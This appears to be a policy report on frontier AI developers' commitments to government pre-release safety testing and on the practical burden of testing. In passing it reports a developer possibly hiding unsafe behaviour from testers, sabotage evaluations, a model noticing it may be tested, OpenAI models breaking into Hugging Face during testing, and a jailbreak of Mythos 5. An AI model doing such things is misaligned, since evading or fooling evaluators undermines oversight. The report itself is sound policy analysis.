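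The wording is ambiguous, since early access presumably means access before release, but priority access could just mean that British officials get access ahead of others who are waiting, possibly after a model is already on sale. In his announcement, Sunak did not say which models the promise covered, how long testers would have, or when the promise would end. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

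The two sides soon disagreed about the kind of access. According to TIME, the government asked for the model weights, which the companies considered their most valuable intellectual property. The companies refused, partly because handing weights to one government would make it harder to refuse many others, "democratic or not". Officials then realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted that making it had been a mistake.

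This was an early form of the burden argument, and a fairly strong one, because each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. But the companies used it to limit the kind of access they gave, not to refuse testing. By January 2025, UK AISI had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each company that made the 2023 promise had therefore let Britain test at least one model early, which is weak evidence that they would do so for every major release.

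Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute would ask for model weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

### What companies agreed to at Bletchley

The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 produced two documents. On the first day, the EU and 28 countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, the EU and ten countries, not including China, discussed testing with leaders from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The dispute over what developers promised is about the document from that second meeting, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

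This document is a chair's statement in which Britain, as host, summarised the session. According to the statement, participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together "to collaborate on testing the next generation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) models". Developers acknowledged their responsibility to devise and carry out safety tests. Most of the other commitments are by governments, which planned to build their own testing capability, share results and work towards common methods. The statement does not commit any company to giving a model to a particular institute, and it includes no deadlines or lists of models.

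Many people nevertheless thought companies had promised more. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* said the companies had agreed that agencies in ten countries and the EU would test new models before and after deployment. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* described an agreement among 27 governments, which seems to mix up the two documents. It did add that the agreement was non-binding and that nobody knew which models it would cover, or when.

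Sunak also encouraged the broad reading. He said at the end of the summit that, until then, only the companies developing new models had tested their safety, and added, "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework." The chair's statement set a first milestone for Britain's new institute: to be ready in time to assess the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024. Britain clearly expected to test other countries' models, since American companies developed most of the leading ones. But the companies did not promise to help the institute meet this milestone.

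The text gives the broad reading some support. It says that tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", and the participants welcomed cooperation on outside evaluation before deployment. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access, so a company that refused every outside evaluator would go against what its own leaders had endorsed.

That falls well short of access for every institute, though. Under the statement, governments are to ensure that outsiders evaluate "frontier AI models developed within their countries", and to work with other governments "as appropriate". Governments also planned to share the results, where safe, with the countries where a model would be deployed. On this plan, the American institute would take the lead in testing an OpenAI model, and Japan would receive the findings rather than the model. A government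 could even meet its responsibility by making sure that a private evaluator, rather than a government body, did the work.

One clause in the arrangement preserves the responsibility of governments to protect their citizens when their country uses a model developed elsewhere. A government could cite this clause to defend a law requiring access, such as the one the EU now has, but the clause alone doesn't entitle it to demand anything from a company.

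The companies at Bletchley agreed to cooperate on testing. They did not promise every institute pre-deployment access, and the statement alone does not commit them to giving it to Britain. Britain has a stronger claim to access from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic because of the promise those three had made five months earlier. Based on these two documents, its claim to access from Meta, Microsoft or xAI is weak.

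The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 centre on safety frameworks, which a developer can write and publish without giving a model to any government.

### The agreements with the US institute

In August 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the U.S. AI Safety Institute, announced that the institute had signed separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agreement set up a framework for the institute to receive "access to major new models" both "prior to and following their public release", according to Quality Digest's reprint of the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

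This wording is clearer than Britain's. It covers access to "major" new models both before and after release. But the announcement does not define "major", and the agreements are not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

In May 2026, the institute, by then renamed CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI's agreements "enable government evaluation of AI models before they are publicly available". They also cover testing after release and on classified systems. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The announcement leaves out how much notice a company must give and how long a test may last.

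CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies these as the ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. This matters for the burden argument because it shows that companies and governments can openly change a voluntary agreement when circumstances change.

None of these agreements gives another country's institute access. The American and British institutes have run joint tests on a version of Claude, so work for one institute has sometimes served both. But as NIST describes them, the American agreements do not oblige CAISI to share its results with anyone.

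### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 is often described as giving the government 30 days with a model before the public gets it. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is a little different. It told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could do three things:

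- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model"
- give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who would get early access so that they could strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order itself contains no promise by any developer. It also says that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

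The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, who would get the model before the public. A developer that followed every step could therefore wait longer than 30 days before its public launch. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden advise developers to plan for the delay and customers to prepare for new models to arrive later. But 30 days is a maximum, and the government could finish sooner.

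The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that in May Trump declined to sign a draft that allowed a window of up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The final figure was closer to 14 days than to 90. Developers thus had some success in shortening the delay before the order was issued, and they can still decline to take part if they find a month too long.

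The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. On August 3, the White House said the framework was final, Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). Officials and companies met to review it on August 4. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called the document under review a draft and said it was unclear whether the work was finished. On August 6, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

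On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised the framework in August but had not released it. The government therefore seems to have produced the framework roughly on time, but it shared the details only with selected companies.

Public information about the framework comes mostly from unnamed sources. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly asked for models that are nearly ready to launch. They would hold each model in a high-security environment, log access to it in detail and limit its use by the developer's own employees during the review. Limiting employees' use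 could disrupt developers' work, because they use unreleased models internally.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some companies that release such models worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Companies not involved in the framework cannot check whether that worry is justified or prepare for a test whose criteria are secret. The secrecy also makes the promise hard to enforce, even through public pressure. If a developer gave the government 10 days instead of 30, the public would not know whether it had broken the terms.

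The order may also have created duplication within the United States. In May, NIST had described CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing. Less than a month later, the order tasked the National Security Agency (NSA) with deciding which models count as covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. It put the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of designing the framework, and gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role.

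Davis Wright Tremaine expects CAISI to have a meaningful role in the reviews, which may build on evaluations CAISI has already done. A developer might face a single federal review if the agencies coordinate, but otherwise it could have to satisfy two federal testers as well as any foreign institute that asks for the model.

Critics also question whether the scheme is really voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether the government might use its review period to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions. Levi and colleagues point out that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. The government also has stronger tools, and ten days after the order it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Nolan that the result was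 a "de facto licensing regime". That is probably an overstatement, since any developer can reportedly decline, but a company that depends on federal contracts might not feel free to.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI made further promises on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page and contrasts its reliance on self-policing with the government reviews planned in June.

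The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the accord's wording. Each company agreed to put controls on its models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking. It also agreed to have an internal team check that the controls work, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and to have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

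The accord does not commit companies to giving any government access to their models. An outside auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor and that there is no single testing method. A company could keep every promise in the accord without sending a model to CAISI, let alone to a foreign institute. The accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

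The companies later agreed to some deadlines. After their representatives met officials to discuss the accord, the White House said the companies would form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that they would only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the second date. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the British promise of 2023, because outsiders can see whether a company has announced an auditor, although they can't see how good the audit is.

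The accord may also overlap with state law. From 2028, Illinois auditors must check whether a large developer's internal controls work, which is close to what the accord's auditor is supposed to do. A developer could probably hire one firm for both jobs if the firm met the Illinois rules on independence and expertise.

### Which developers have promised what

The table covers the promises above that could concern outside testing. "None listed" means the developer appears in neither NIST's announcements nor CSIS's list of agreements with CAISI.

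| Developer | Early or priority access for Britain (2023) | Took part in the Bletchley testing session | Testing agreement with the US institute | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Since May 2026 | Yes, through Google |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Since August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Since August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes |
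| xAI | No | Yes | Since May 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Since May 2026 | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | None listed | Yes |
| Amazon, Inflection AI and Mistral AI | No | Yes | None listed | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | None listed | Yes |

Only three developers explicitly promised both Britain and the United States access to their models. In these documents, no developer promises access to the institutes of Japan, Singapore, Kenya or any other member of the international network. Developers may have made private agreements, or may give an institute access without promising it.

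### What the burden argument can and cannot excuse

A developer might reasonably say that it can't prepare a separate test for each of a dozen institutes before every release, since each might want its own secure connection, meetings and time with the company's engineers. For institutes to which it has made no specific promise, this is a good reason to deal mainly with one testing body. The Bletchley statement supports this approach, because it gives the government of the developer's own country the main role in testing and relies on governments to pass the results on.

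One test can serve many governments only if the results reach all of them. TIME reports that UK AISI often doesn't publish its results, for security and intellectual property reasons, and CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified settings that foreign officials may not be able to see. A developer that wants to be tested only once should at least let the tester share a summary with other governments. If it objects to both sharing and repeated testing, those governments get neither the model nor the findings, and the developer is doing more than avoiding duplicate work.

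The argument is weaker when a company has made a specific promise. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already promised Britain early or priority access, although the Bletchley statement might suggest that Britain should wait for American results, since both companies are American. A company can honour its promise to Britain and still decline requests from Japan or France, so the burden of agreeing to those requests does not change the promise. The company also knew in 2023 that other governments might ask, because it cited that possibility when it refused to hand over its weights.

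A company could fairly say that circumstances have changed since then. There are now many more institutes, models may come out more often, and the United States may want up to 30 days with some of them. The company could ask Britain to limit the promise to its most capable models, or to run a joint test with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic have already renegotiated their agreements with the American institute. But the burden of testing doesn't justify a company quietly ceasing to carry out a promise while still taking credit for it.

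It would be hard to show that a company had done this. If a developer gave CAISI a model 30 days before release and gave UK AISI access on launch day, ahead of other outside researchers, the company could call that priority access. British officials could reply that the deal was meant to let them test models before release, which is how TIME describes it. Sunak's public wording does not settle the question, and UK AISI has little power to press the matter. Irving told TIME that the institute has little choice but to stay on good terms with developers while the system is voluntary.

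If US export controls barred British testers from accessing a model, an American company would have a valid excuse for breaking its promise, but the excuse would be the legal restriction, not the burden of dealing with several institutes.

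## What does a government test require, and what does a second one add?

In a typical government test, officials send questions and tasks to an unreleased model running on the developer's servers, then tell the developer what they found before the launch. The developer supplies the model, a secure connection, some computing power and the time of engineers who are probably also preparing the launch. The developer can reuse some of this work for a second government's test but has to repeat the rest.

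The fullest public account of government testing is UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers the institute's first year of tests. Two joint reports by the British and American institutes add detail on particular models. These documents explain what kinds of help testers need but give little information about the hours involved, so outsiders can't measure how much staff time a developer spends.

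### Agreeing on the terms

A developer and an institute usually start with a general agreement and then settle the details of each test. They have to decide which version of the model the institute will get, when, for how long, and who may see the results. Lawyers and security staff have to work on the general agreement, but the developer can reuse it for later models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers could save time by following a common standard, which leaves less to negotiate, and by appointing one person to coordinate each test.

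Britain started testing before it had settled many of these details. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that developers wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if UK AISI found a fault, and that they had urged the institute to work faster. People close to the companies pointed out to the newspaper that developers had no legal duty to delay a release because of a test (Gale, 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*).

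Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that companies had agreed to let governments test models before release and that the institute was putting this into practice. A government spokesperson said that testing was under way, that the institute would share findings "as appropriate", and that companies should address any risks before launch. The spokesperson also called pre-deployment testing a key agreement that companies had signed at Bletchley. That description goes further than the summit's own statement.

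Neither reply included a timetable. The companies' question was fair, because a developer can't plan a launch without knowing how long testing will take.

UK AISI later described a rough timetable. Quick automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a written report. If they suggest a worrying increase in capability, the institute spends another one to two weeks on more manual work, including some probing by experts. For the largest increases, it brings in full expert teams and may run studies with human participants, which can take several weeks. The institute described these stages as a pilot and a work in progress.

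Even with this timetable, a developer can't know in advance how long a test will take, because that depends on the results. A test takes longer if the model turns out to be more dangerous, and the developer may not learn that it needs a longer test until shortly before the planned release.

### Providing the model

This step would have been much more demanding if companies had agreed to UK AISI's early request for model weights. With the weights, officials could have examined the model's inner workings and perhaps moved it to government hardware secure enough for classified questions. But companies had spent millions of dollars to prevent anyone from copying those weights, TIME reports. Their refusal probably made little difference to the institute at the time, because in January 2025 it still lacked the equipment and expertise to study weights.

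Testers connect to a model that stays on the developer's servers, but they need more access than a customer would get. UK AISI asks for both the version that will go on sale and one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch off the safety filters and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the institute's own examples. Testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who found a way around it.

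Supplying the unrestricted version may take little extra work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the company tested several such versions itself. Developers also give versions with weaker safeguards to CAISI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

Keeping that version secure is harder, since anyone who stole a tester's login could use a model that rarely refuses. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and permissions limited to what each tester needs. They warn that a developer may not have staff with the knowledge or time to set these up. Deeper access requires more of this work, although a developer can provide that access while keeping the weights on its servers.

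Testing also takes longer when the version supplied is faulty. US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) report that the early version of OpenAI's o1 they received had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. Both institutes had to adjust their software to compensate, and they cautioned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

### Protecting the tester's questions and the developer's secrets

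When testers use the developer's servers, the company's employees could watch. Some researchers feared that a company might then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. TIME reports that Britain reached a compromise in which the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. The testers ask about harmless substitutes instead, reasoning that a model able to help with those could also help with the dangerous versions.

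Companies normally use logs to spot misuse and stolen logins, and Charnock and colleagues recommend recording who connected to a server and what they did. Under this compromise, a developer that promises not to keep such records loses some of that protection, possibly on a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

The risk looks greater after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports. Developers therefore have good reason to want to monitor what their models do in any test. One option is for the tester to keep the logs and hand them over only if something goes wrong.

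Some tests require classified information. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has formally partnered with Anthropic since February 2024 to test the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks. It protects its secrets by giving Anthropic only general measurements and guidance. CAISI's agreements also allow tests on classified systems. A developer would presumably have to install a copy of its model in a government facility for these tests, which would bring back the problem that the British compromise avoided.

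The institutes have to protect the developer's secrets too. UK AISI hires security professionals, regularly tests its own defences, and limits each project to a named list of staff. It uses separate code names for the company and each test so that colleagues outside the project don't learn which model is coming. A careful developer would want to check such arrangements at each institute before connecting to it.

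### Running the tests

UK AISI designs its tests, and drafts the form of its report, before it gets the model. This shortens the part of the process that the developer has to wait for. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), in their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe what happened once they had access:

1. Staff ran the tests on a set of practice tasks and looked for faults that might make the model seem weaker than it was.
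2. They changed their instructions and software to fix these.
3. They ran the full set.
4. They reviewed the results and wrote a report.

For o1, some faults remained after the full run, so staff returned to the practice tasks and then ran everything again.

Testing required modest computing power in 2024. In the American cyber test of o1, the model had ten attempts at each of 40 tasks and could send up to 100 messages per attempt, so a full run took at most 40,000 messages, very few compared with the traffic of a commercial chatbot. US AISI and UK AISI spent far less than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks, although they note that a bigger budget might have revealed stronger capabilities.

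Staff time is probably the scarcer resource. UK AISI wants regular technical discussions, before and during a test, with the employees who have the most experience evaluating the model. It asks them how to get the best performance out of the model, what safeguards the company plans, and what its own tests found. Presumably few people can answer these questions, and the same people are also running the developer's own tests before launch.

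### Discussing and publishing the results

Both institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before the models came out. The developer then needs staff to check the findings, decide whether to change anything, and repeat its own tests if it does. It doesn't need the institutes' approval, and the institutes warn in both joint reports against treating the results as a sign that a model is safe or ready for release.

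Developers also negotiate with each government over what to publish. In the Sonnet report, the British institute withheld its biology findings while the American institute published its own. Anthropic doesn't publish the NNSA's nuclear results, but it printed UK AISI's conclusions on Opus 4.5 in the institute's own words and added a paragraph comparing them to Anthropic's internal tests. So a developer that works with several governments may have to keep track of different confidentiality rules for each one. UK AISI was still working out how to tell a company about a finding that might affect national security.

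### What a second tester adds

The table estimates how often a developer has to do each kind of work, based on how the institutes describe their tests.

| Work for the developer | How often | What a second tester adds |
|---|---|---|
| General agreement | Once per institute | A new negotiation, reusable for later models |
| Model version without safeguards | Once per model | Very little |
| Accounts and secure connection | Once per institute, with new permissions for each model | Another setup and security review |
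| Written background on the model | Once per model | Some further questions |
| Computing | Every test | The cost of its own tests |
| Technical discussions | Every test | More hours from the same engineers |
| Review of findings | Every test | More hours, fewer if the testers report together |
| Fixing weaknesses | Once per weakness | Only the weaknesses that the other tester missed |
| Calendar days | Depends on timing | None if the tests run side by side, otherwise the full length of the test |

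A second test should therefore cost less than the first, especially if the developer has worked with that institute before. But the developer can't save much of its engineers' time. Two institutes testing side by side need the same people in the same week, and testing one after the other delays release. These problems arise even if both institutes are efficient, and they are the most convincing part of the argument that separate tests burden developers.

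If a second institute finds a way around the safeguards that the first one missed, however, fixing it is extra work but doesn't duplicate earlier work. The developer would presumably want to know about the weakness anyway.

### The joint American and British tests

Britain and the United States tried early on to reduce the repeated work. On April 1, 2024, they signed a memorandum of understanding under which their institutes would align their scientific methods, exchange staff and run a joint test on a publicly available model, according to techUK's *The UK and US Announce a Partnership to Safety Test AI*. When the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, it planned to work with the British institute on giving the two companies feedback, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and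 OpenAI* (2024).

The institutes then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and o1 that December. Each institute ran its own tests, although they called the tests joint. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes the Sonnet tests as parallel and "separate but complementary". The institutes advised each other on methods and on interpreting the findings, and published a single report for each model.

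The joint approach probably saved the developer some meetings and waiting, but it didn't halve the testing. Both institutes tested Sonnet's biological, cyber and software skills and the strength of its safeguards, using different tasks.

The o1 results show why a second test on the same subject can still be useful. The American institute used 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the British one used 47, including 32 that it or its partners had developed privately. Both counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

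| Cyber test of o1 | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| American, all 40 challenges | 45% | 35% |
| British, "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
| British, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 46% | 46% |

A reader might conclude from the American figures alone that o1 was better at hacking than earlier models, but from these British figures alone that it was no better or slightly worse. The differences are small (the American gap of ten percentage points is only four challenges), so chance may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a government that relied on either test alone would have been more confident than the evidence allowed. Private challenges also help because a model is less likely to have seen the answers during training.

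The institutes tried a different kind of cooperation in October and November 2024, when American, British and Singaporean staff ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. According to NIST, they wanted to learn how to test together rather than discover anything new about the model, and their technical experts met every week. Sharing a test can move some of the work from the developer to the testers. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, saw these projects as the first real signs of collaboration but questioned whether they would last under the incoming Trump administration.

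### When several testers look at different risks

Later tests were sometimes more specialised. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic describes the work of three government bodies. UK AISI examined whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a company used it internally, and found no cases of sabotage. CAISI's experts examined whether it could help with biological threats. The NNSA partnership covered nuclear and radiological risks. These three subjects barely overlap, though the institutes may also have run tests that Anthropic didn't describe in detail.

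Two of the three testers belong to the US government, but merging them would save little work here because the combined tester would still need all the same specialists.

The nuclear tests probably save Anthropic some work. The company runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and depends on the NNSA, which has knowledge a private company couldn't easily or legally obtain. Without the agency, Anthropic would have to find another way to assess the risk or release its models without checking for it.

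The British institute's focus has also changed from model to model. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that UK AISI had tested Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. A developer could reduce duplication by agreeing with the institutes on which risks each will test for in a given model, although the o1 results suggest that some overlap is worth keeping.

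### How long testers get

Developers don't always reveal how long an institute had access to a model. The table gives the publicly available figures for government tests of three recent Anthropic models.

| Model | Tester | Time with the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Anthropic |
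| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, including at least 2–3 days of probing by experts | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and only partly checked. Its figures for Opus 4.5 match Anthropic's own. According to the list, many outside tests have no published length, so Anthropic's numbers may not be typical, and Anthropic may look the least generous with testing time because it discloses the most.

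These periods are short by the standards governments and researchers have proposed. The EU Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most outside evaluations, and the June 2026 US order allows up to 30 days. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. According to miclchen, OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access to GPT-5 four weeks before its August 2025 release. A longer period is therefore possible, at least for a private tester.

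For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, a week-long test by a second institute would have added no time before release if it ran alongside the first, and about a week if it didn't, which seems manageable. A dozen institutes testing for a week each, one after another, would take nearly three months. Anthropic was releasing models only a month or two apart in early 2026, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, so it couldn't have fitted nearly three months of testing between releases. Developers who say they can't give every institute its own turn are right, but these figures don't justify refusing a second or third tester.

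### Limits on the testers' side

Testers can be short of time and access to models, which affects how much a second test is worth. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days with a model instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with a cap on usage, so they may run out of capacity before finishing. The article names only private testing organisations. If a government institute also has to share a connection, adding another tester slows down the others, though the developer could fix this by raising the cap.

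Computing costs have also risen since the 2024 tests, because newer models need to be tested on longer and harder tasks. Good tasks can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cyber test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with foreign governments. Several institutes could split the cost by sharing a library of such tests, but the answers are more likely to leak if more people see the tests.

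The shortage of specialists may be the hardest to fix. UK AISI says that expert probing takes so much effort that it usually tries each scenario only once, and that it can't practically run studies with human participants for every risk. It faces these limits despite £100 million in public funding, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, according to TIME in January 2025. The American institute borrowed experts from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to review o1's work on the cyber challenges. A new institute in a smaller country would struggle to find people with equivalent expertise.

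A tester with too little time may be unable to reach any conclusion. miclchen reports that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had access to a version of Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the launch and declined to give a formal assessment because it needed much longer to develop the right experiments. More testers with equally short access wouldn't have solved that problem. A developer with a fixed number of staff hours might learn more from giving two capable institutes three weeks each than from giving six institutes one week each.

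Testing could also start earlier. UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on a "proxy", an earlier version similar enough to the final model for the results to carry over. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change significantly over 20 business days, which makes the similarity hard to guarantee. UK AISI tested an early version of Opus 4.5. The released model refused fewer harmless requests than that version and said somewhat more often that it might be in a test. Anthropic saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage and expected UK AISI's main finding to hold for the released model.

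Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before anyone releases it. The developer would have to support testers for longer, but would do less of that work in the busy weeks before launch. Several institutes could do their slow work on an early version, then spend a few days checking the most important results on the final one.

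## Why have some governments not been given models to test?

The best-documented refusals of 2026 involve Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The EU waited about five months for access to one of them. UK AISI had tested earlier Mythos models but did not receive the newest in September. In the published accounts, neither Anthropic nor any official blames the work of running another test. The explanations supported by evidence are US government restrictions and, in the EU's case, a long negotiation over terms.

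### The models and the dates

There have been three versions of Mythos, though news reports often don't specify which one they mean. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can use them. Claude Mythos 5 followed on June 9, together with Claude Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards against misuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 came out on September 1.

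Some reports confuse Mythos Preview with Mythos 5. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says UK AISI got access to Mythos 5 in April, but the April model was Mythos Preview.

The cloud provider AWS (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 "with its full cyber and bio capabilities retained". UK AISI could therefore probably test Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, but it lacked Mythos 5.1, the version needed to measure how much the model could help a hacker or someone trying to make a biological weapon.

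| 2026 | UK AISI | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
|---|---|---|
| April | Has Mythos Preview | No access to Mythos |
| Late May | No reported change | Anthropic offers access, terms unsettled |
| June 12–30 | US order bars foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Same order applies |
| July | Tests Mythos 5 | Still waiting |
| Early September | Tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release; does not get Mythos 5.1 | Gets Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1; also has GPT-6 Astra |
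| October | US drops its objection to early access for Britain | No reported change |

### Why Britain had Mythos before the EU did

Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, and UK AISI was the only one outside the United States, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had already promised the institute early access, and the institute had tested several of the company's models. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on June 16 that the institute had "both Mythos and Fable before they were released".

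The EU had no existing arrangement to build on. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and it got access through negotiation rather than the Commission's legal powers, which did not take effect until August. After weeks of talks and a meeting in San Francisco, Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May. The Commission confirmed the offer on June 1 but said that nothing was final.

Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that "months of wrangling over the type and scope of ENISA's access" followed. Info.sk, a small Slovak outlet, adds that one sensitive question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return, but Business Standard's fuller account doesn't mention this.

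### The June export order

On June 12, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic disclosed the order, and a US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, but it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night (for the timing, see Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). One member of the House of Lords said the company was given less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality. The law firm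 Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised other developers to consider whether they needed controls for doing so.

The risk intelligence company RANE (2026) reports that the order came after Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5. The White House was reportedly worried that China could use it. Anthropic played down the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to IT Pro, but tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access to its models.

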